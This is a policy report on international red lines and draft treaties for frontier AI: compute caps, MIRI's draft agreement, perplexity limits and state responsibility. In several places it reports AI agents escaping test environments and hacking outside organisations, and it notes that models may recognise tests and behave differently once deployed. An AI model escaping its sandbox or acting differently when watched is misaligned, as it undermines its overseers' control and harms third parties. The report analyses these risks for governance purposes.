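| | Uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Developers | Capability tests and checks on who has access |
| | Deploying AI that facilitates the development of weapons of mass destruction | Developers | Trials that compare people with and without the model |
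| | AI that can replicate or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation | Developers | Capability tests and development records |
| | AI that people could not shut down at once after losing control of it | Developers | Shutdown drills |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence before scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Everyone | No test specified |
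| Miotti, in Persuasion | Any development of superintelligence | States, which would bind their developers | Chip supplies and satellite images of data centres |

Both lists cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and self-replication or self-improvement, but they often apply at different stages. IDAIS would forbid a system that can carry out a serious cyberattack, so a developer would be in breach as soon as it had trained one. The campaign's example forbids only the uncontrolled release of such a system, so a developer could still build one and use it internally. This difference matters greatly to a company that keeps its most capable models on its own servers.

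Several of the campaign's other examples would barely affect frontier developers. A ban on giving AI control of nuclear weapons would bind the few governments that have such weapons, and the rule on autonomous weapons would apply mainly to armed forces.

### Are the lines clear, and are they red?

Critics object that these examples are neither clear nor red. Two honest inspectors would apply a clear line in the same way, but they could disagree about these because IDAIS does not say how much help with weapon design is "substantial" or how much power is "undue".

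Some of the proposed prohibitions are also less absolute than they sound. Under the IDAIS rule, a developer may let a system improve itself as long as a person approves and helps, so a manager who signs off on each stage might satisfy it. Participants at the Athens Roundtable expected governments and companies to cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough.

The experts in London also discussed much clearer rules, such as a ban on systems that update their own weights while in use. An inspector could check compliance fairly easily, but the ban would also cover harmless software that keeps adjusting to new data. They also suggested keeping advanced models away from large cloud computing services, which would rule out many of the AI agents that programmers now use every day.

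The other part of the objection is that developers may already have crossed some of the lines. According to Miotti's article, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it found that the model had an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. If Mythos could do this autonomously and cause serious losses, it crossed the IDAIS line before any customer used it. Under the campaign's example, though, Anthropic was probably in compliance, because it controlled the release.

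Miotti also quotes the head of the US National Security Agency, who said that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The quotation leaves unclear how much human operators helped the model, which matters because the IDAIS line applies only to autonomous action.

Better evidence on autonomy dates from July. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that OpenAI disclosed its agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. A regulator could reasonably conclude that these systems were able to do what IDAIS wanted to forbid. The companies could reply that nobody had shown serious financial losses, and IDAIS set no figure for what counts as serious.

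The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. The campaign's website cites 2025 assessments in which Anthropic rated its newest model a medium risk for biological misuse and OpenAI rated its own a high risk. A model that fully met OpenAI's definition of "High" would seem to "facilitate the development" of a weapon, which the campaign's example forbids. But OpenAI could also have given the high rating only because it had not ruled the ability out.

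The objection is therefore largely right about clarity, and the cyber incidents make it at least plausible that developers have already crossed one of the IDAIS lines. If they have, a treaty would have to require governments to make companies withdraw or restrict existing models, which is much harder than promising not to build something that nobody has yet.

Drafters could avoid this by setting higher thresholds. The campaign's cyber example partly does this by including fully autonomous attacks on well-defended infrastructure, but it also includes mass password-stealing scams that a novice could run, a far lower threshold.

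### Making the lines usable

Supporters reply that the examples are starting points and that experts can make them precise. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began listing ways to misuse AI in its field in March 2026, and the campaign wants diplomats to build on such work. The campaign also suggests harmonising the limits companies have already written. For example, OpenAI's framework commits the company to halt further development of a model above the critical level of cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

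Uplift studies are one way to quantify a vague term. Researchers compare performance on a task by people alone, people using an AI model, and the model alone. If 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with ordinary internet access and 25% complete it with a model's help, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, or multiplied it by 2.5. Drafters would still have to decide which figure to use, how large an increase is too much, and which harmless task should stand in for work on the weapon.

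Some of the experts in London doubted that such limits could work for self-improvement. AI systems already help to train other AI systems, and their share of the work can grow gradually, so any cut-off would be arbitrary. An arbitrary cut-off could still work. Speed limits are arbitrary too, but drivers know what they are and police can measure violations. A more serious difficulty is that a capable model might behave well during testing and differently afterwards.

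The other reply is that states often agree on a prohibition first and work out the details later. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, banned a whole class of weapons without an inspection body. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with such a body, which has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. On this view, demanding exact thresholds before any agreement would likely prevent one.

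The history of the Biological Weapons Convention only partly supports this argument. States never added an inspection body to the convention, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme while a party to the treaty. An agreement in principle can set a standard by which others judge a state, but it does little to detect cheating.

The campaign also points to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which many states negotiated without the largest military powers. A similar coalition could bind its own members to a frontier AI ban, but without the United States and China, the ban would leave out nearly all the developers it was meant to stop.

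### What middle powers have already banned

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found little tested wording in national law that negotiators could borrow. They chose jurisdictions that matter to AI policy but host no frontier developer, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched official texts for rules on general-purpose AI, including binding law, guidance, strategies and unpassed bills. They coded each provision separately and asked outside experts to check the results.

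The 101 selected documents contain 127 prohibitions. Of these, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. More than three-quarters of the capability bans come from the United Arab Emirates, Australia or India. No prohibition specifies a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

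The prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found are a poor match for the red-lines debate, which is largely about capabilities that a regulator could test before release. The gap is widest for the most severe risks, with only one prohibition on help with CBRN weapons and none on offensive cyber capabilities.

Even governments that address the same danger use different rules. On loss of control, ethics guidance in the United Arab Emirates forbids AI from autonomously hurting or deceiving people, while the Australian state of New South Wales asks for a real-time kill switch and limits on self-replication. India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions, and under the EU's code of practice, developers promise not to proceed in certain circumstances. These rules differ too much for a negotiator to simply combine them into one treaty clause.

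Most of the 127 prohibitions also have weak arrangements for detecting violations. The text of 56% specifies no detection mechanism. Of the rest, over half rely on the regulated organisation to monitor itself, and only 14%, or roughly eight prohibitions, identify a separate monitor. Absolute bans are the most likely to lack a detection mechanism (27 of 39 do), because many are in criminal statutes or ethics charters that rely on complaints, ordinary policing or concern for reputation.

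Middle powers have good reason to concentrate on uses, because they have to govern models built by foreign companies and cannot license those companies. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that such countries have little hope of constraining frontier development and should focus on how people deploy the models.

The study excluded military and national-security rules, and it counted general laws only if they explicitly addressed AI. It would therefore leave out a criminal law against making biological weapons, even though that law would apply to someone who used AI to make one. The jurisdictions are not a representative sample, and one of the study's five authors works for The Future Society, which helps run the red-lines campaign. Still, these limitations do not undermine the main finding that few governments have restricted what a model may be able to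 do.

The EU has the most developed set of binding bans. Article 5 of its AI Act forbids several practices besides social scoring and subliminal manipulation, including collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet, sorting people by biometric data to infer their political opinions, and most real-time facial recognition by police in public places. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But 90% of the EU prohibitions in the mapping are conditional. For example, police may use real-time facial recognition to search for a missing child.

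Eight of these EU prohibitions fall outside the campaign's six areas of risk, because they protect civil rights rather than prevent catastrophe. The EU does regulate frontier models, but by requiring developers to assess and reduce risks. Its law shows that lawmakers can ban AI practices in a large market and attach serious penalties, but it offers little precedent for banning a capability.

### What governments signed in 2026

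Finland's president and Norway's prime minister initiated a joint appeal that more than 20 leaders issued on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

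Reports differ on how many countries signed. The launch list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, matching The Straits Times' count. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined by then, or the higher figure may count Finland twice, since both its president and its prime minister signed. The Call remains open to other leaders. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were absent at the launch, and that the Call is not binding and sets no technical thresholds.

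The Call contains no prohibition either. The capability thresholds it describes resemble red lines, but crossing one would lead only to a meeting. The meeting could still be useful if its participants had the power to order a halt, which the signatories left undecided.

The Berlin group AlgorithmWatch criticised the initiative for a different reason. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Enforcement would be quicker and would suit incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. But it would work only after a violation, and only in places that have suitable laws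 and are willing to use them.

France, which had not signed at the launch in September, hosted a separate meeting on 9 November. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that ten AI companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

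The companies promised to inform the public about known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and create ways to shut the models down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Governments and companies agreed to develop a common evaluation framework and publish non-sensitive results in a shared repository. Governments also plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers. These measures could help inspectors enforce a future ban, and the promise of a shutdown mechanism comes close to one of the campaign's examples. But the Paris Call sets no shared risk limits, and CeSIA said it lacks teeth.

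The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have their own talks. In 2024 their leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest they have come to a common red line, although it concerns their armed forces and does not affect developers. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, but Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

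In remarks on 10 November reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen later that month would advance a new dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing models before release and keeping humans in command. A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The announced agenda included no ban on any kind of AI development.

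The red-lines campaign wanted an international agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, and it is not meeting that deadline. Its organisers also described a more modest result, in which the General Assembly would welcome a set of red lines and invite negotiations, or a group of ministers would launch treaty negotiations. Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call achieves this smaller goal. Governments have moved towards common testing and incident reporting but have not decided what to forbid.

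### Signatures and opinion polls

Campaigners often cite public support as a reason for governments to act. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. About 64% thought developers should either never create it or wait until it is shown to be safe and controllable. About 5% supported fast development with little regulation.

The 64% includes people who would accept superhuman AI after proof of safety and people who would reject it permanently, so it should not count as support for a permanent ban. The survey also covered only one country, leaving out public opinion in China, which would matter just as much to a treaty. The organisation that paid for the survey campaigns for a prohibition. Respondents may have given little thought to a ban's drawbacks, such as delayed medical research or foreign inspectors in American data centres,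 and a poll that described them might get a different answer.

More than 300 prominent people have signed the Global Call, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both signed the Statement on Superintelligence, so the idea appeals to people who agree on little else. But neither list is a representative sample of expert opinion, because people who disagree have no reason to sign.

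Most signatories also cannot put a ban into effect. The 11 heads of state and ministers who support the Global Call are all out of office. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals, so their signatures do not commit their employers. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, but the text contains no specific red lines, so signing did not oblige it to stop anything.

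## Draft agreements that turn a prohibition into a measurable limit

A ban on dangerous AI is hard to enforce until someone decides what an inspector should measure. Several draft agreements therefore limit a proxy, a quantity that tends to rise with danger but is easier to observe. Most limit the amount of computation used in training, while OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki would limit how well a model predicts text.

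Miotti and the policy researcher Akash Wasil wrote an early draft treaty in 2023. It would forbid anyone to develop an AI system using more than an agreed amount of computation. States would also prepare emergency plans, protect whistleblowers and negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce the cap. Later drafts go into more detail about where to set the limit and how to handle dangers the limit doesn't cover.

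### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has produced one of the most detailed drafts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) goes through each article.

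Article I, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, prohibits members from developing or deploying superintelligence, or letting anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until developers can build such systems safely, which could take decades. They doubt that developers will learn to control superintelligence before they build it, but their case for a halt assumes less. They write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and that governments take strict precautions against far smaller risks in the nuclear industry. A government that put the chance at one in a million would have much less reason to accept the other fourteen articles.

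An inspector could not recognise superintelligence before someone had built it, so Articles II and IV limit training computation instead.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The developer would report its code, data and expected FLOP for each run in the monitored range. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run, and the treaty's technical body could pause it if the results were alarming. The same body could authorise specialised runs, such as those for medical purposes.

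The cap is very low by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the cap. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example would reach the cap in about seven hours. Even two open-weight models that Scher and colleagues describe as near the frontier in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, used four to five times the compute the cap allows.

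Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They chose a low cap because they think setting it too high is far worse than setting it too low. They also expect better algorithms to make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable by the time any agreement takes effect. This margin has already proved useful. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of Anthropic's frontier models, even though they could have used up to 100 times the compute MIRI would allow.

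#### Chips

Article V would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip with three to ten times the computing capacity of most home computers. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

A short calculation shows why this limit fits the training cap. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and in practice a training run might achieve 40% of that speed. Sixteen chips would therefore reach the cap after:

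10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

The same chips would pass the 10^22 monitoring threshold in 18 days. A small laboratory could easily break the reporting rule, but it would struggle to train a prohibited model unless it worked with many others over the internet.

Under Article VI, chip factories would have to accept monitoring or close, and the technical body would have to approve sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Under Article VII, any monitored facility would have to close if inspectors could not confirm what its chips were doing. Confirming this would probably require continuous physical access at first.

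#### Research

A fixed cap would lose its effect if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Article VIII therefore restricts research on more efficient chips, on training spread across many locations, and on methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". The technical body would supervise some of this work, and members would have to prohibit the rest. MIRI cites the precedent of the American "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapons counts as classified from the moment someone discovers it.

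The research rule is much harder to apply than the training cap, because no number separates a significant increase from an insignificant one. Officials would have to argue about wording, as they would with "substantial" in the IDAIS red lines. A researcher could also discover a better training method on a small computer, well below any chip threshold. The training cap in MIRI's draft, though precise, therefore depends on this vague rule to remain effective.

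#### Who decides, and what happens to violators

An Executive Council would govern the agreement by unanimous consent, with the United States and China as its first members. Below it, the Coalition Technical Body would track chips, test new models and update the thresholds. Its director-general could change key thresholds in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Either government could therefore block a lasting change, even one the technical staff considered urgent. Developers in other member countries would be subject to limits set by two foreign governments, unless the Council admitted more members.

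A member that suspected another of a violation could demand an answer within five days. The Council could respond to a confirmed violation with closer monitoring, a call for sanctions, or an order to give up AI hardware. Under Article XII, if credible evidence showed that a state or private group was trying to build superintelligence, members could freeze assets, refuse visas and, in an extreme case, attack the project's facilities with cyber or military force. An attacker would have to limit harm to others, explain its reasons publicly, and stop once the project stopped.

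MIRI argues that states have always acted against threats to their security, and cites Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter as a precedent for lawful force. But under Chapter VII the Security Council authorises force before it is used, while under Article XII the Executive Council would decide after an attack whether it had been necessary. The first reviewers would be the United States and China, which would also be among the states most able to carry out an attack. The prohibition of aggression is a peremptory norm, so Article XII could not make an otherwise illegal attack lawful.

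#### What a developer could still do

A frontier developer would have to stop building larger models but could keep much of its business. The agreement allows continued use of existing AI, so the company could still sell access to its current models, set prices, design products, and decide which requests its models refuse. It could train small models without asking anyone and improve its existing models within the post-training limit. Research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation would remain legal.

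The caps apply to new training and do little about models that already exist. A company whose current model could help a novice make a biological weapon would still choose most of the safeguards itself. MIRI's agreement is therefore a poor substitute for the red lines on weapons, although it would stop developers from training much more capable models.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement has drawbacks. The world would go without beneficial AI systems, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could expose sensitive information. They also expect losses for industry and financial markets, and some openings for authoritarian control, though fewer than they see on the current path.

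### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a milder use of the same measure. Under its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a developer whose training run passed a compute threshold could continue under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the company's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

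A badly chosen threshold would do less damage under this treaty than under MIRI's draft. If it were too low, developers of harmless projects would face audits but wouldn't have to abandon their work. A developer with a safe model and good security could keep building larger models and choosing its own methods. The treaty would therefore suit governments that are unsure how dangerous AI is and want to be able to stop a project if evidence of danger grows.

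However, the threshold only determines which developers the auditors visit. Someone must still judge whether a risk is unacceptable, often from tests that models can recognise. Institutes from different countries might also interpret the same results differently, especially when the developer is one of their own national champions. MIRI's cap avoids these disputes because it prohibits any run above 10^24 FLOP, regardless of test results.

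The conditional treaty's audit of governance is more unusual. Outside auditors would assess how a company makes its decisions, and serious failings could contribute to a pause. Companies would keep their internal governance but would have to convince the auditors that it worked. California, by contrast, lets each company decide what its safety framework contains.

### Pachocki's limits on perplexity

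*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on OpenAI's website on 22 November, proposes limiting what a training run achieves instead of how much computation it uses. Pachocki regards modern AI as mainly the result of training a very large text predictor, and thinks most other techniques harness the intelligence this produces. If he is right, the quality of the predictions should show how far AI has advanced.

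Perplexity measures that quality. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. The tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the natural logarithms, and averages them with the sign reversed:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model assigned to the actual tokens. An average loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which is equivalent to choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. If further training reduces the loss to 1.8, perplexity falls to about 6.0. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

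OpenAI published the loss, which it also calls log-perplexity. The test text is a fixed collection of the company's own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation, while GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could benefit from working through a problem in steps. It also reports that below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

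These differences are larger than they look, because probabilities multiply across a text. With a fall from 0.91 to 0.76, the better model gives an actual passage of 100 tokens a probability about three million (e^15) times higher. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics at about 0.76. He expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

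He therefore wants developers to stop at common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a milestone in monitoring AI. They could then move on to the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Pachocki considers this urgent because AI could produce an avalanche of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. According to Free Press Journal, he wrote in the footnotes to his post that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models. He expects AI to speed up monitoring research too, but probably not enough to keep pace.

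#### What the proposal leaves open

The proposal gives a unit for its limit but no number. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki specified neither the first limit nor when it would start. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters found that the proposal also did not say what the milestone was, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. A company could therefore announce that its monitor was good enough and continue.

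The limits would also be voluntary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed them and suggested discussing perplexity under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with Trump in September 2026. That accord is not legally enforceable. Pachocki's limits would become a universal prohibition only if governments applied them to every developer, including those that don't want to slow down.

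Other companies responded by publishing figures. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and reported a loss of 0.819. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, this was close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The same newsletter warned that securities law might keep Anthropic from releasing its figures until after 14 December, because the company had recently sold shares to the public, but Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. These responses suggest that commercial secrecy is a smaller obstacle than many people assumed, though keeping to a limit is far riskier for a company than publishing a graph.

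### How the measures can fail

Better algorithms weaken a cap on computation. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year. After three years, a training run at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The technical body could lower the cap, but only if it noticed the improvement and its decision wasn't vetoed.

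A limit on loss would address this problem better, because a more effective pre-training algorithm lowers the loss however little computation the developer uses. Tenobrus, a METR employee whose personal comments thezvi quotes, doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computation for this reason. Much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

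#### Training after pre-training

A perplexity limit is weaker than a computation cap when a model improves after pre-training. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years of progress separated them. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of that progress, including the shift to models that reason before they answer.

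Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the effect in open-weight reasoning models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. With base-model perplexity held fixed, the index rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether perplexity was measured on code, web pages or a mixture.

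If closed models followed the same pattern, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect could well be smaller, because companies unable to improve pre-training would put more money into post-training. MIRI's draft deals with this more directly by capping post-training at 10^23 FLOP.

Pachocki links the breakthroughs in mathematics to a lower loss, but thezvi notes that almost everything about the models was improving at the same time, so some of the gain may have come from methods that a perplexity limit would not restrict.

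#### Computation during use

Both measures largely miss the computation a model uses after training. Pachocki lists this as a weakness of perplexity in a passage reproduced by Mint's *Explained*. When a model writes out a chain of thought, its abilities increase drastically but its perplexity stays the same. A developer could also let a model work on one problem for a week, or run thousands of copies that check each other's answers.

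A cap on training computation has the same gap. Under MIRI's agreement, inspectors would at least know where the chips were and could check whether they were training a new model or running an existing one. But running an existing model would be legal, so if someone found a much better way to use existing models, the models' abilities could rise without any prohibited training.

#### The choice of test text

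The loss also depends on the text the tester chooses. A model trained mostly on code will do better on code than on poetry, and OpenAI's test measures only how well a model predicts OpenAI's code. Rival companies might reasonably object to a limit defined this way, and they cannot check their own scores without access to that code.

The way a model divides text into tokens also affects the result. Suppose model A uses tokens that average 4 bytes and has a loss of 2.0 per token, while model B uses tokens of 5 bytes and has a loss of 2.4. Model B looks worse, but each of its predictions covers more text. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, has suggested that companies may need to report bits per byte instead:

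bits per byte = loss per token ÷ (bytes per token × ln 2)

This gives about 0.72 for model A and 0.69 for model B, so B is the better predictor. Microsoft could skip the conversion for MAI-2 because it divides text into tokens the same way OpenAI does. The problem may also affect OpenAI's own curve. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If they don't, the long period of little change after GPT-4 may partly be an artefact.

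A company close to a perplexity limit would also have an incentive to cheat by making its base model do badly on the test, whereas companies normally want high scores. For example, it could leave code out of pre-training and add it later, when the rule no longer required a measurement. An independent inspector could make this harder by testing the model on many kinds of secret text.

Drafters would also have trouble deciding how far apart to set the limits. No model can reach a loss of 0, because text always contains something unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible value. Pachocki expects that as loss nears that value, smaller falls in loss will bring larger jumps in intelligence. If he is right, evenly spaced limits would allow a bigger jump in intelligence at each step.

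Drafters also cannot predict what lies beyond a limit by extending the trend. Du et al. (2024) argue that some abilities appear only when loss falls below a certain level, so models with a higher loss cannot be used to predict all of a model's abilities. This supports Pachocki's view that loss matters. It also means that developers might choose a first limit and discover that it was already too late.

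#### A budget for research

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest using legislation or voluntary commitments to limit how much computation a company uses to improve AI capabilities. The limit would cover more than the final training run, so it could include the experiments that a normal compute threshold leaves out. Companies could use the rest of their computation for safety research, some product development, and serving customers.

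This approach requires someone to sort a company's work into categories. Westover and Sheffield would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than miss one that speeds up AI, and they accept that the boundaries between categories are unclear. A company might describe a training experiment as safety research, since better understanding of a model can improve both its safety and its performance. Westover and Sheffield suggest that dropping the exemptions for safety or product work would make the rule easier to apply, but it would also discourage work that most people want companies to do.

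A company could stay within a research budget, as it could within MIRI's cap, and still accelerate progress if AI helped its researchers get more from each experiment.

### Would any of this work?

A draft agreement can show whether its rules are consistent and who would have to give something up, but not whether governments would sign it or companies would obey it. Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it immediately, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist. They also warned that new methods of developing AI could make it less effective.

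Their argument for worldwide membership depends on rough estimates of how quickly others would catch up. If the United States paused alone, they think a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years. They expect most other states to join because of American and Chinese influence, with benefits for members and sanctions for those that resist. This is plausible for countries that depend on imported chips, but it is a political forecast that the treaty text does not make more likely.

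MIRI supports many articles of its draft agreement with precedents from arms control, including the rules for consolidating and inspecting missiles under the START I treaty. Governments have accepted similar clauses for other technologies, but they may not accept all of them together for a technology on which some of the world's largest companies depend. Missiles are also much easier to define than a significant improvement in a training method.

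MIRI also does not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement immediately. They could begin with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, while each country tracked its own chips. Next they would set up secure channels between officials and give notice of major training runs. After that, they would test inspection methods and negotiate limits. The alert system that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. But neither country has to give up a model to report an incident, so success at this stage would be weak evidence that they would later accept a cap.

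The proposals differ as much in who would decide as in what is measured. MIRI's agreement would give developers the least control over their future models, while Pachocki's would let companies set the rules together.

| Proposal | Proxy | Who has authority | What developers can still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Training computation | States, later with an international agency | Everything below the cap, subject to national law |
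| MIRI | Training computation and size of chip clusters, plus restrictions on research | An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, with a technical body | How to sell and safeguard existing models, and what to train below 10^22 FLOP |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Training computation, as a trigger for audits | A network of AI safety institutes | What to train and how, unless the institutes order a pause |
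| Pachocki | Perplexity and other measurements | The developers that agree to the limits | Everything short of the limit, and for now whether they have reached the milestone |
| Westover and Sheffield | Computation spent on improving capabilities | Legislators, or companies through voluntary commitments | Which research to fund within the budget, and how to use the remaining chips for permitted work |

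## How international law has reached private firms

Most of these agreements would place duties on states, but private companies train nearly all frontier models. International law does not normally treat a company's conduct as an act of its home state. If a treaty prohibited states from training models above a certain size and OpenAI trained one, the United States would not automatically have violated it. Governments have faced the same problem with smelters, satellites, chemical plants and refrigerants, and drafters of an AI prohibition can borrow their methods.

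### When a company's conduct counts as a state's

Under the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the United Nations' International Law Commission, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The acts of ministries, courts and armed forces always count as the state's own. A private body's acts also count while it is exercising governmental authority under the law, as a company does when it runs a prison.

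Article 8 attributes a private person's conduct to a state if the person was acting "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of, that State". The International Court of Justice had already set a strict test for control in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels, but the Court would have held it responsible for their abuses only if it had effectively controlled the operations in which they committed them. A government that gives a developer contracts and cheap electricity has far less control than this test requires. State ownership is not enough by itself either, because the Commission's commentary treats a state-owned company as a separate entity.

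A state can also become responsible for someone's conduct afterwards, by adopting it as its own. Iran did so in 1979, when its government endorsed the militants who had seized the American embassy. A government that discovered a prohibited training run and adopted it as a national project might likewise become responsible for it.

Attribution would therefore cover a state-run AI project or a firm acting on government orders, but rarely a developer's commercial decisions. If a treaty relied on attribution alone, a government would have a reason not to find out what its developers were doing.

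### The duty to prevent harm

A state can be held responsible for failing to take reasonable steps to stop private actors on its territory from harming other states. This duty is called due diligence. The classic case concerned a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible and set operating rules for the smelter. However, Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and the damage was visible.

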